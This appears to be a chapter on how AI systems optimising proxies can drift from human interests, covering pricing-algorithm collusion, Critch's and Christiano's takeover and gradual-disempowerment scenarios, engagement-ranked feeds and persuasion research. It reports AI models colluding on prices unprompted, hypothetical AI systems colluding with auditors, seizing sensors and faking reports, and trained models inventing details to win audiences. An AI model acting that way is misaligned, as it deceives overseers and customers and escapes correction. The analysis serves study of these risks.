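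Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether simple programs would discover such a strategy by themselves. They used *Q-learning*, a form of trial and error. Each program keeps a table with a row for every situation, meaning the prices that the sellers charged recently, and a column for every price it could charge next. Each cell holds an estimate of the long-run profit from charging that price in that situation. After each round, the program updates the cell it has just tried:

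new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this round + δ × best estimate for the new situation)

Here α sets how quickly the program learns, and δ, which is below 1, sets how much future profit counts. The program learns about punishment through the last term. If a price cut starts a price war, the estimates for the price-war situations are low, and the update passes some of that low value back to the estimate for cutting the price.

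In the basic experiment, two identical sellers faced customers with fixed tastes. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each setting, each lasting until the programs' behaviour settled. Prices typically ended up somewhat below what a monopolist would charge and well above the competitive level. When one seller cut its price, the other punished it for a limited time, and then both gradually returned to high prices. Nobody had told the programs to collude, and they couldn't communicate. With three or four sellers, the collusion was weaker but still substantial.

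The punishment matters because high prices alone could be a mistake by the programs. In an earlier experiment by Waltman and Kaymak, programs without memory, which couldn't punish, restricted output even more than programs that could. The programs without memory had probably failed to learn the best strategy, and a firm would soon stop using such software.

Calvano and colleagues' programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to finish learning. A run of 300,000 rounds would take more than 800 years if the programs set prices once a day, or about seven months if they set them once a minute. Prices began to rise much earlier, but the researchers left open how long this would take in practice.

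### Language models as sellers

Language models largely avoid this delay because their developers have already trained them. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put them in a similar market and gave each model all the past prices and the demand for its own product. They told each model, in everyday language, to maximise its firm's long-run profit. They didn't suggest punishing a competitor or avoiding price wars, or reveal that the competitor was a machine.

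The models quickly and consistently reached prices well above the competitive level. The researchers compared two sets of instructions that differed in only a few lines. One repeated that the model should focus on long-run profit, while the other mentioned that a lower price could increase sales. Both led to high prices, but the first led to higher prices and profits close to a monopolist's. A regulator would find nothing suspicious in those instructions, since employers routinely ask managers to think about long-run profit.

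Models given the first set of instructions also wrote more about avoiding price wars when reasoning about what to charge. To test whether this reasoning affected prices, Fish and colleagues went back to an earlier point in a session, replaced the model's reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars, and let the session continue. The model then set substantially higher prices.

This behaviour seems to persist in better models. The main results held with GPT-5.2, a much newer model, and in tests with random noise, uneven demand and different pricing systems competing against each other. Fish and colleagues also cite a study by Han, Huffman and Liu, which found that human managers with high cognitive skills preferred to keep prices high, while less skilled managers started more price wars and earned less. If every shop uses AI to set prices as skilled managers do, customers may see fewer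 price wars.

Automated pricing is already common in real markets. Calvano and colleagues cite a study of more than 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon, in which over a third of sellers had automated their prices by 2015. According to Fish and colleagues, the share of pricing jobs that are AI jobs has grown more than tenfold since 2010, and firms that adopted AI pricing saw faster growth in their markups, the gap between price and cost. The faster growth is weak evidence of collusion, because markups would also grow if the software found customers who were willing to pay more, or if firms with growing market power were more likely to buy it. Firms seldom disclose how their pricing software works, so outsiders cannot easily tell which explanation is right.

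Sellers may find other ways around competition. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which language models ran firms that sold several goods. Without communicating directly, the models divided the market by specialising in different goods. The paper also describes work by Affonso (2026) in which online platforms and sellers separately learned to exploit the biases of shoppers' AI agents. Their strategies reinforced each other at the shoppers' expense. A household that uses an AI agent to be better informed could therefore become easier to mislead.

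These simulated markets leave out much of what limits collusion in real ones. No new competitor arrives when prices are high, and no manager overrules the software for fear of a lawsuit. The experiments show that such systems can find a profitable way to avoid competition and will use it without being told to, but not how long the collusion would last once people tried to stop it.

Other tests measure whether a model can run a whole business. In Vending-Bench, which the company Andon Labs introduced in 2025, a language model manages a simulated vending machine over a long period. It orders stock, sets prices and pays a daily fee, and its score is its final net worth. A high score is evidence of commercial skill, but the customers are simulated too, so nobody can ask them whether they got good value.

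### More code, few extra downloads

Even a firm's owners can lose out when managers rely on a convenient measure. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity far more than it raised software releases, but found no matching rise in downloads. A manager who judged an AI tool by the amount of code produced would greatly overestimate how much it had improved results with users.

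Some of the extra code may still improve products that people already use, and new software takes time to find an audience. But code has to go through review and testing before anyone can use it, and writing more of it doesn't speed up those steps. Maintainers may also reject AI code that passes automatic tests, as they often did in METR's study.

A firm that mistakes activity for results wastes its own money, so its owners have a reason to find the error. Rivals that find it first also gain. Anyone defending the most pessimistic predictions about automated firms has to explain why these market pressures would stop working.

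### The production web

In the best known of these stories, the firms sell people excellent goods at very low prices. Andrew Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, describes a "production web" that develops roughly as follows:

1. Companies buy software that recommends more profitable decisions, and managers find that it can do almost all of their work.
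2. Companies that automate less fall behind, so the rest follow.
3. Automated companies in construction, materials, utilities and manufacturing trade mainly with each other, until they need nothing from companies outside the group.
4. Banks run by people are too slow for them, so they switch to digital currencies, and auditors lose the paper trail.
5. Even the companies' own directors can't tell whether the companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity".
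6. People eventually realise that the companies' objectives don't include human survival, but they depend on the companies too much to stop them. The companies gradually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need.

The law doesn't intervene partly because prices are low. American antitrust policy relies on a consumer welfare standard, which is based on harm to consumers, and these consumers have never had so many cheap goods. The damage is like the waste in the river, but it comes later and affects everyone.

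Critch varies the details to show how little they matter. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate too, and governments demand detailed reports from the companies. Countries with looser rules then attract the companies and grow rich, and stricter countries either relax their rules or fall behind. Critch attributes the outcome in every version to competitive pressure to produce. He wants to reduce that pressure as well as make companies behave better, because if only one company improved, others would take its place.

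Christiano asked why the shareholders in this story get so little. A company that served its shareholders would automate and trade in the same way, but it would eventually spend the proceeds on things they wanted. Critch answered that the directors would lose control gradually. Regular meetings with an automated chief executive would slow a company down, so its board would tell the system to act without meetings, even if warned that it would then follow their wishes less closely. Every board might prefer that all boards keep meeting, but a company whose board was the only one to do so would be at a disadvantage. Christiano replied that a system which keeps its directors happy while drifting away from what they really want is a standard example of failed alignment.

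Christiano and Critch also disagreed about how much ground a company would lose to competitors by looking after people. Suppose the average owner reinvests 99% of her income, while another reinvests 95% and spends the rest on human needs. Christiano estimated that by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, the second owner's share would have fallen by about half. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the share of income reinvested, the fall is slightly less than a third. Either way, a company could look after people for a very long time before competition made it insignificant. Critch thought the advantage of ignoring human values would be larger in the early years, and would build up in steps too small to provoke regulation.

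Christiano's calculation assumes that the second owner really controls how her companies spend the remaining 5%.

### Wealth on paper

Soon after Critch's story, Christiano published a related one in which AI systems run factories, invest people's savings, design weapons and audit one another. People can no longer evaluate the systems' plans, so they judge them by results such as dividends, popular products and rising account balances.

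At first the failures are easy to recognise. An AI adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and the client finds out when he tries to withdraw it. A factory's AI systems collude with its auditors to report an excellent quarter when it had no real revenue. Developers respond by penalising systems for frauds discovered later and by adding audits, cameras and other sensors.

In an interview with Filan (2021), Christiano compared such a system to an employee who cares only about good performance reviews. If a manager never stays fooled for more than a month, she can stop most cheating by reviewing each month's work instead of each week's, because the employee then has to behave in ways that still look good a month later. This fixes every observed problem, but not deceptions that last longer or are more elaborate than those people have already caught. By the end of Christiano's story,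 machines have built most of the sensors. The machines seize control of these sensors, and the reports stay perfect while people die or lose all power. This wasn't his forecast, since he expected alignment to be somewhat easier and the outcome better.

The owners lose control of their wealth before AI systems seize any of it. Suppose a woman with $10 million in shares tells her AI adviser to spend $1 million on a clinic. If she can visit the clinic, talk to patients and dismiss an adviser who failed to build it, her wealth gives her real control over resources. She loses that control once all her information about the clinic comes from systems rewarded for satisfying her, and any system she could hire to check them is rewarded the same way. A court would still recognise her as the owner, and her account balance may still be rising.

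At about the fifth step in Critch's sequence, the directors still have the legal right to give orders, but they no longer know which orders to give or whether anyone has carried them out. Christiano's 2019 post describes investors whose advisers manipulate them into thinking that their money has made a difference. He gave Filan the example of a rich person whose instructions never seem to lead to anything, and who can't find out whom to hold responsible. The same loss of control across a whole society is part of what researchers call gradual disempowerment.

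Human fraudsters have put investors in this position many times, but their victims could usually turn to police, accountants and courts outside the scheme. In Christiano's story, those institutions come to depend on the same kind of AI systems that run the firms.

### What keeps firms in check

A sceptic can reply that firms have employed large numbers of clever people to seek profit for centuries. Firms have often profited by lying, forming cartels and polluting, and societies have responded with advertising rules, antitrust law, product liability and environmental regulation. Even Christiano thought that today's economy mostly produces things that people want.

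These checks also apply to automated firms. High prices attract new competitors, and Calvano and colleagues found that collusion weakened as the number of sellers rose. Customers who feel cheated can leave, perhaps with help from an AI that compares offers. Firms also remain responsible for their software. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, an official at the US Department of Justice, who warned companies in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance". Like customers, shareholders don't want a system to deceive them, so they will pay for more trustworthy ones.

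In a discussion of Critch's story, Carl Shulman argued that a few powerful governments could stop competing companies from destroying everyone, and have regulated companies for much less serious reasons. He thought honest AI advisers would warn these governments in time, so the story required governments' AI systems to be severely misaligned as well as those of companies.

Software may even be easier to regulate than people, because investigators can rerun its decisions with one step in the reasoning changed and see how the price changes. Fish and colleagues did essentially this with language models, which would be impossible with a sales manager. A regulator could also test a pricing system in thousands of simulated markets before a firm used it.

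This is a strong case against expecting profit to become a useless proxy soon, but some of the checks depend on conditions that AI changes. Human cartels usually need meetings and messages, which leave evidence and witnesses, whereas two pricing models can keep prices high without meetings or messages. A government could ban the high prices themselves, but it would then have to decide which prices were too high. Customers can punish a firm by switching to a competitor only if the competitor behaves differently, and competing firms may rely on the same few models with much the same instructions. A company that wants to dump waste also needs employees willing to do it and keep quiet, and an automated company would need fewer of them.

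Liability works best when a victim can identify the harm and trace it to a firm. It would probably deal with a faulty filter sold by an automated company much as it does now. It offers much less protection against damage that builds up over decades, with thousands of companies each contributing a little.

### Companies with a public purpose

Some AI companies have tried to protect themselves against the profit motive through their legal structure. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* assesses these attempts using a theory from Hart and Zingales. Suppose a company's shareholders want it to avoid pollution, and a bidder who plans to pollute offers them a high price for their shares. Each small shareholder knows that her decision will hardly affect the result, so she doesn't feel responsible and sells. Directors who expect this and want to keep control may decide to pollute before a bidder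 appears. Hart and Zingales call this tendency *amoral drift*.

Anthropic is a *public benefit corporation*. Under Delaware law, the directors of such a company must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and a stated public benefit. The company's official purpose therefore includes some things that profit doesn't measure, but the directors decide how much weight to give them, and courts rarely second-guess those decisions. Only shareholders who own at least 2% of the shares, or $2 million worth, can sue to enforce the purpose, so the other people the company affects have no way to enforce it in court.

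Anthropic also created a trust with the power to elect three of its five directors once the company had raised enough money. The trustees serve one-year terms, and two of the original five had left and not been replaced when the chapter appeared. According to the company's legal advisers, the company and certain groups of long-standing shareholders can sue the trustees. The chapter points out that shareholders might sue trustees who hurt the company, but presumably wouldn't sue those who let it take profitable risks.

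OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later created for-profit subsidiaries under the nonprofit board's control. It capped investors' returns at up to 100 times their investment. At that multiple, Microsoft could receive $1.3 trillion on its $13 billion investment, so the cap would matter only if OpenAI became one of the largest companies in the world. In November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and within days Altman returned and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that it would turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation.

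The chapter concludes that both companies guarded against the wrong people. They limited the power of ordinary shareholders but gave large stakes in future profits to employees and suppliers, whom it calls "superstakeholders". An AI company can't easily resist them, because it needs scarce researchers and enormous computing power.

Similar structures have worked better in several European countries, where charitable foundations own many firms. Research suggests that these firms are fairly profitable and socially valuable, especially when the foundation's directors keep some distance from the firm's managers. So a company can sometimes protect a purpose other than profit for a long time.

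But directors can't tell from a company's legal structure whether it is achieving that purpose. A board that wanted to benefit humanity would still have to judge its company by revenue, test results and reports, and the company's own AI systems might produce more and more of those reports. The company would also face the same competitors as before. The directors in Critch's story were already worried about what their companies were doing to people, but they had no reliable way to find out.

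## Feeds that rank content by engagement

Social-media companies make most of their money by selling their users' attention to advertisers. Users pay nothing, so a company can't tell from its sales which posts users value. Instead it measures *engagement*, meaning clicks, likes, comments, shares and viewing time, and treats posts that get more of it as more valuable to the users who see them.

Critics claim that ranking posts by engagement changes what people see, changes what they believe, and harms society over the long run. Researchers need only an afternoon to check what people see, but they have to control people's feeds for weeks or months to find out whether beliefs change. They can't test the claim about long-run harm in the same way, because nobody can run a ten-year experiment on a whole society.

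### From predictions to a feed

When someone opens a social media app, software collects posts it could show, and a model trained on past behaviour predicts how likely they are to like each one, comment on it, share it or keep watching. The software multiplies each prediction by a weight, adds up the results for each post and puts the posts with the highest totals first. Twitter's ranking in April 2023 used predictions of ten kinds of engagement, including replying to a tweet and lingering on it for at least two minutes, according to *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023).

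The company chooses the weights, which can matter as much as the predictions. Suppose a local newspaper posts an accurate report on the council's budget, and a campaigner posts an angry attack on the council. The model predicts how 1,000 viewers would respond to each post.

| | Accurate report | Angry attack |
|---|---|---|
| Likes | 100 | 40 |
| Emoji reactions | 4 | 10 |
| Long comments | 2 | 10 |
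| Score if every action counts as 1 | 106 | 60 |
| Score if they count as 1, 5 and 30 | 180 | 390 |

The predictions are the same, but the new weights reverse the order. With reactions weighted at 5, the angry post ranks first whenever a comment counts for more than 3.75 likes. A comment that thanks the reporter adds as much to a post's score as one that insults the campaigner. Neither score measures whether a post is true, so accuracy affects the ranking only through how people respond.

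### Facebook's 2018 change

Facebook used the weights 1, 5 and 30 in a point system that it adopted in 2018. That January its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the News Feed, where users spent most of their time, would favour interaction between friends and family. He cited research suggesting that passive viewing, especially of video, was worse for well-being than interacting with others, and said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal investigation based on internal documents, described a less public motive: comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that users might eventually leave.

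The company called its new measure *meaningful social interactions*, or MSI. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment earned 30. The points also depended on whether the people interacting were friends, strangers or members of the same group.

The change worked by the company's own measures. Time on the platform fell as predicted, but the decline in comments slowed, and the number of people using Facebook each day mostly rose in tests. Users also found posts from close friends more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But when Facebook's data scientists repeatedly surveyed users that summer, many said the quality of their feeds had fallen.

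In the autumn Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were spreading while articles on self-care and animals struggled. One BuzzFeed list about things white people say had attracted 16,000 comments, many from people criticising it or arguing about race. He wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". The social media team of a Polish political party estimated that the change had taken its posts from half negative to 80% negative. Facebook's researchers heard similar complaints from parties in Spain, Taiwan and India.

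Facebook's own data scientists reached much the same conclusion as the publishers and political parties, who had their own reasons to blame the company. BuzzFeed's traffic, for example, had dropped 13% in the first half of 2018. The data scientists traced part of the problem to a boost for posts that were likely to collect comments and shares as they passed down long chains of reshares. Early tests showed that reducing this boost for civic and health information reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. The tests are better evidence than the complaints because they changed one part of the ranking and measured the result.

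Staff then proposed reducing the boost for other content. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg was willing to test the idea but wouldn't launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". In August 2021 Facebook announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely someone was to comment on or share political content.

Facebook's spokesman, Andy Stone, denied that a ranking change was the source of the world's divisions, and said some partisan divisions had been growing since long before social media existed. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said people will find ways to exploit any optimisation, and that the company had a team working to limit the damage.

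Christiano expected that people would at first notice failing proxies and repair them. Facebook's change was partly such a repair, since the company had evidence that passive viewing was bad for its users and switched to a measure that gave it less weight. Publishers and political parties then adapted to the new measure, which is an example of adversarial Goodhart, and Facebook's staff noticed within months. A broader fix stalled because Zuckerberg judged it by its effect on the metric it was meant to correct.

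### Effects on what people see

A person who follows angry accounts will see angry posts under any ranking. To separate the effect of the ranking from people's choices of whom to follow, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown and the ten newest tweets from the accounts the user followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets, in random order.

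| Measure | Algorithm's tweets compared with the newest tweets |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Strength of political leaning | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 |
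| Reader wants to see tweets like this, political tweets only | −0.18 |

The differences are measured in standard deviations of the ratings for the newest tweets. If those ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 would make the average tweet the algorithm chose angrier than about 68% of the newest tweets.

Twitter's experiments had already shown that people spend more time on the platform when the algorithm chooses their tweets. For political tweets, then, the algorithm was getting more of people's attention with material they said they wanted less. For tweets in general, people slightly preferred the algorithm's choices, which also made them feel happier. Engagement seems to have been a tolerable proxy for what people wanted overall, but a poor one for political tweets.

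The audit covered only the top ten tweets on one occasion, and people pay more attention when reading tweets for a survey than when scrolling normally. But Milli and colleagues got broadly similar results when GPT-4 rated the tweets instead. The comparison may even understate the effect, because people had probably found some of the accounts they followed through the algorithm.

Later in 2023, after Twitter had become X, other researchers compared its two feeds again. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports that posts from news organisations appeared 58% less often in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, while posts from political activists appeared 27% more often. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports a controlled experiment in which personalised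 rankings that rewarded engagement led people to consume more extreme political content.

It is well established that ranking changes what people see, but the change isn't always for the worse. During the 2020 US election, researchers moved consenting users of Facebook and Instagram from the normal feed to a chronological one. IDDP's *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), a summary from a research institute at George Washington University, reports that these users then saw more untrustworthy content on both platforms, though less uncivil content on Facebook. The normal ranking was apparently keeping some bad information away from people on those platforms at that time.

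### Effects on what people believe

The 2020 experiment also measured people's political attitudes, and the chronological feed had no detectable effect on them, even though people spent much less time on the platforms. It was one of a series of studies that independent academics carried out with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. Other teams removed reshared posts or political advertisements, and *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) tested the effect of showing people less from sources that shared their politics. None of these changes measurably reduced polarisation. In a commentary, *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested*, Garcia (2023) wrote that the results showed the limits of trying to depolarise people by changing their feeds.

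These studies are the best evidence against the claim that engagement ranking divides people, but they have several weaknesses. The researchers measured attitudes within about three months, and people's loyalty to a party rarely changes that fast. Only the participants' feeds changed, so publishers and politicians still wrote for the normal ranking. The studies needed Meta's cooperation, and a platform can alter its algorithm during a study without the researchers knowing. The participants had also spent years with the algorithm already, and a few months without it may not undo its effects.

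Gauthier and colleagues tested this last possibility on X. In 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Some participants had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand and others the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effects of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

Switching the algorithm on moved political opinions in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, 25% of people who switched to the algorithm considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, probably because it had led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts still appeared in the chronological feed. However, only about a quarter of participants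 had been using the chronological feed. They had deliberately chosen it and may have differed from the others in ways that the researchers couldn't measure.

This helps explain why the Meta experiments found so little, but it doesn't show that engagement ranking in general makes people more conservative. X's algorithm promoted conservative content in particular, and Gauthier and colleagues note that the effects may depend on what a platform's owner wants. Neither switch changed people's party loyalty or their *affective polarisation* (dislike of the other party and its supporters).

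Other researchers have changed affective polarisation by moving particular kinds of posts up or down people's feeds. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 people during the 2024 US presidential campaign (*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, 2024, published in *Science* in 2025). A language model scored each political post for eight attitudes, including hatred of the other party and support for political violence, and marked posts that expressed at least four of them. After three days with their normal feeds, some participants saw far fewer of the marked posts for a week, and others saw more.

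Participants rated their feelings about the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts became about two degrees warmer than a control group, and those who saw more became about two degrees colder. The first group also felt less angry and sad while using the feed, and the second felt angrier and sadder, but Piccardi and colleagues found no lasting effect on their emotions. The hostile posts attracted no more engagement than milder political posts, although political posts in general attracted more than other posts. Ranking by engagement may therefore promote hostility mainly by showing people more political posts.

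*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger and longer experiment on Facebook, Reddit and X. From September 2024 to February 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 9,386 people to either their normal feeds or one of five alternatives. On average, the alternatives reduced the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other party by 1.5 degrees. That gap has been growing by about 0.6 degrees a year in the United States, so the reduction would offset roughly two and a half years of growth. The researchers found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for political violence.

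The extension changed feeds only on desktop computers, so a platform that applied the same ranking to phones might achieve more. The result is less secure than the size of the sample suggests, because polarisation was one of ten main outcomes and only 3,739 people answered the final survey. But it agrees with Piccardi and colleagues' result, which makes it more believable. Six months of mild changes also did no more than one week of a targeted change, which suggests that such effects don't keep growing.

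Together, the experiments provide moderately strong evidence that a feed can slightly shift some political feelings and opinions. The evidence that engagement ranking itself has made people dislike each other more is weaker, because these shifts came from selecting posts by their content, and experiments that only turned the ranking off found no such shifts.

### Effects on society over time

Experiments on individuals can't show what happens when everyone's feed changes at once. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of research on how opinions form and spread, notes that a new feed algorithm also changes how people interact. A newspaper won't rewrite its headlines because a few thousand volunteers see a different feed, but it might if the whole platform changes. In 2018 some European parties told Facebook that they had shifted their policy positions to do better under the new ranking. If they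 did, the change affected even voters who had never used Facebook.

The harm to society could therefore be much larger than the experiments suggest, but there is little direct evidence that it is. Partisan hostility in the United States was growing decades before social media. As Stray and colleagues acknowledge, researchers disagree about whether disliking the other party makes people less supportive of democracy or more likely to support violence. Most users rarely encounter misleading information on these platforms, so ranking can't do much harm just by spreading it.

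Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which people who were paid to deactivate their Facebook accounts became less polarised. That is a stronger result than the experiments on ranking produced, but it reflects the effect of everything on Facebook, including friends' posts.

A proper test of how ranking affects a society would give different countries different rankings and wait for years. When platforms change their ranking for everyone, researchers can compare society before and after, but other events may also have caused the differences they find. For example, insults and threats on Spanish political pages on Facebook rose by 43% in the 15 months after the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017. Facebook introduced its new ranking during that period, but the bitter national argument that also began then would have produced more insults under any ranking.

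### Replacements for engagement

A platform could rank posts by what people say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by reordering the roughly 20 tweets they had collected for each user, putting those the user most wanted to see first. The top ten were less angry and less partisan than the ones Twitter's algorithm had chosen, mostly because they included fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the user's own side. Hostility towards the other side remained about as common, so a feed ranked this way might show people fewer insults to their own side but just as many to their opponents.

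When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without such hostility, the problem largely disappeared. The original result might also change if there were more tweets to choose from, because about half of the 20 came from the engagement-based feed, which may have contained few polite tweets from the other side.

Few users answer surveys, so a platform would need a model to predict how everyone else would answer. Like a reward model, this model could make systematic mistakes that content producers learn to exploit. People's stated preferences can also favour flattery, as OpenAI found when it trained ChatGPT on users' thumbs-up ratings.

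*Bridging-based ranking* rewards posts that people on both sides of a political divide approve of. Suppose 90% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans approve of one post, while 50% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans approve of another. With equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, the first post has the higher average approval, 50% compared with 47.5%. A simple bridging system could score each post by its approval in whichever party liked it less, in which case the second post would win by 45% to 10%.

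Stray and colleagues included a version of this among their five alternatives. It replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would find valuable, interesting and engaging. The estimated effect was a reduction in polarisation, but one too small to distinguish from zero. Two other alternatives had clearer effects. One ranked compassionate and thoughtful posts higher and insults and outrage lower, and the other added news from 95 reliable outlets with a range of political views.

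On average, the five alternatives reduced the time people spent on Facebook and Reddit by less than half a minute a day on each, but increased the time spent on X by about a third of a minute. This suggests that X wasn't using the best possible ranking even for its own business, and could have reduced polarisation without losing users' attention. The exception was the alternative based on approval from both parties, which reduced time on X. People also reported slightly worse experiences on social media on average, especially if they saw the added news, so users might resist some of these changes even if platforms accepted them.

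The experiment couldn't show whether anyone would game the new rankings, because publishers had no reason to write for feeds that only a few thousand people saw. Stray and colleagues expect that if a whole platform adopted such a ranking, politicians and journalists would respond with more constructive posts. That is plausible, since a party that learned to post attacks because attacks spread could also learn to post other kinds of content.

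But people who post could also learn to produce whatever most easily wins approval from both parties. A post blaming a foreign country for high prices might please Democrats and Republicans alike, and so might a false rumour that both already believe. Activists could pose as supporters of the other party to make their own posts look popular across the divide. If a language model predicts approval, people could test hundreds of wordings on a similar model before posting. An honest report that one party dislikes would rank below all of these.

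A company could look for such problems by asking a random sample of users each month what they had learned from their feeds and checking some of the answers against the facts. If it never used the results to rank posts, publishers would have little reason to try to influence them. Facebook ran broadly similar surveys in the summer of 2018 and learned that many users thought their feeds had got worse, but it kept the new ranking.

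## AI systems that write and explain the news

A language model can write a post, adapt it to the reader and answer questions about it afterwards, whereas a social-media feed can only choose among existing posts. Christiano had this kind of work in mind when he distinguished helping people find the truth from persuading them, and increasing their knowledge from making them feel less uncertain.

### Persuasion, felt understanding and knowledge

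Suppose a town will vote on whether to build a waste incinerator. Amira leans slightly against it and asks an AI system for an explanation. She might get any of these replies:

| Reply | Changes her vote | Makes her feel informed | Increases her knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A moving story about a neighbour who needs a job | Yes | No | No |
| A fluent account of how the filters work, with an invented figure for emissions | No | Yes | No |
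| A report on why two engineers disagree about the emissions | No | No | Yes |

The invented figure satisfies her but misinforms her. Learning that the engineers disagree helps her understand the question better, although it makes her less sure than before.

A company can find out within minutes whether the reply changed how Amira plans to vote, by asking her before and after she reads it, and whether it satisfied her, by asking her to rate it. To find out whether she knows more, someone has to know the incinerator's true emissions, test her on them, and do the same for every other subject readers ask about.

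A system trained on audience response could learn to tell satisfying false stories without anyone intending it, if audiences tend to prefer invented details. In a hypothetical example, a model writes two versions of each news story, readers pick one, and the developer trains the model on the winners. At first, 5% of versions contain an invented detail. Readers choose a version with an invented detail over one without 60% of the time, perhaps because it is more vivid, so about 6% of the winners contain one. If the model learns to match the winners exactly and the developer repeats the process, the share reaches about 25% after ten rounds. If readers instead notice the inventions and choose the version without them 60% of the time, the share falls below 1% over the same ten rounds.

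### Models trained to win an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social-media users. The models worked from real Amazon product descriptions, biographies of candidates for the US Congress, and news articles. For each document, a model wrote two versions of a sales pitch, campaign message or post. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, played 20 people with different biographies, who commented on both versions and chose one. El and Zou then trained the writing model on the version the majority preferred. In a variation, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. They instructed the models to stay truthful.

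The table gives the results of the variation. Each trained model competed against its own untrained version, so 50% would mean no improvement. GPT-4o judged which messages were false or misleading.

| Task | Model | Contests won after training | False or misleading messages, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% |
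| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

Many of the fabrications were small. One trained model wrote that a watch case was made of soft silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. Another wrote that a bombing had killed 80 people, when the article gave a toll of at least 78. A customer who read about the silicone would probably feel better informed than one who read a vaguer but honest pitch.

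False content rose in five of the six rows, but in every row more than nine in ten messages contained none. El and Zou's best-known figure, a 188.6% increase in disinformation on social media, is a rise from 1.7% to 4.8%. Their abstract also pairs one model's gain in votes with the other model's rise in election disinformation. Llama's social-media posts became both more popular and more accurate, so pleasing an audience doesn't always require inventing things.

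The results also changed when El and Zou described the simulated audience members by age, sex, education, income and where they lived instead of by biography. The trained models still won more contests, and deceptive sales pitches still increased, by 18% on average, but election disinformation showed no average change. The researchers had checked GPT-4o's verdicts by hand on only 20 messages for each kind of harm, so GPT-4o could have wrongly flagged a few per cent of honest messages without the check revealing it. An error of that size would be about as large as the rates in the table.

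A simulated reader also can't look anything up, return a watch case that turns out not to be silicone, or remember who misled it before. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might punish fabrications, which would reduce the problem. They also showed people pairs of product descriptions, one written by Llama before training and one after. People preferred the trained model's description in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), which is close to the simulated result. The comparison doesn't show whether they liked the false details or something else, such as a livelier style.

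Developers have some control over this kind of training. When El and Zou tried to use OpenAI's service to train one of its models on campaign messages, the company rejected the job because the content concerned elections. They met no similar barrier for sales or social media.

### Persuasion through quantity

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest experiments on persuasion, in which 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 language models about a political issue. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers also rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims the language models had made, using an AI model they had validated against professional fact-checkers.

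Researchers tried eight strategies for getting a model to change people's opinions, including storytelling and appeals to the participant's moral values. Telling the model to provide facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a simple instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average. Talking with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message by the same model.

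Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate, but accuracy fell under the conditions that made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to provide information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other strategies. That version was 3.5 points more persuasive than one from August 2024, but its share of accurate claims was about 13 percentage points lower.

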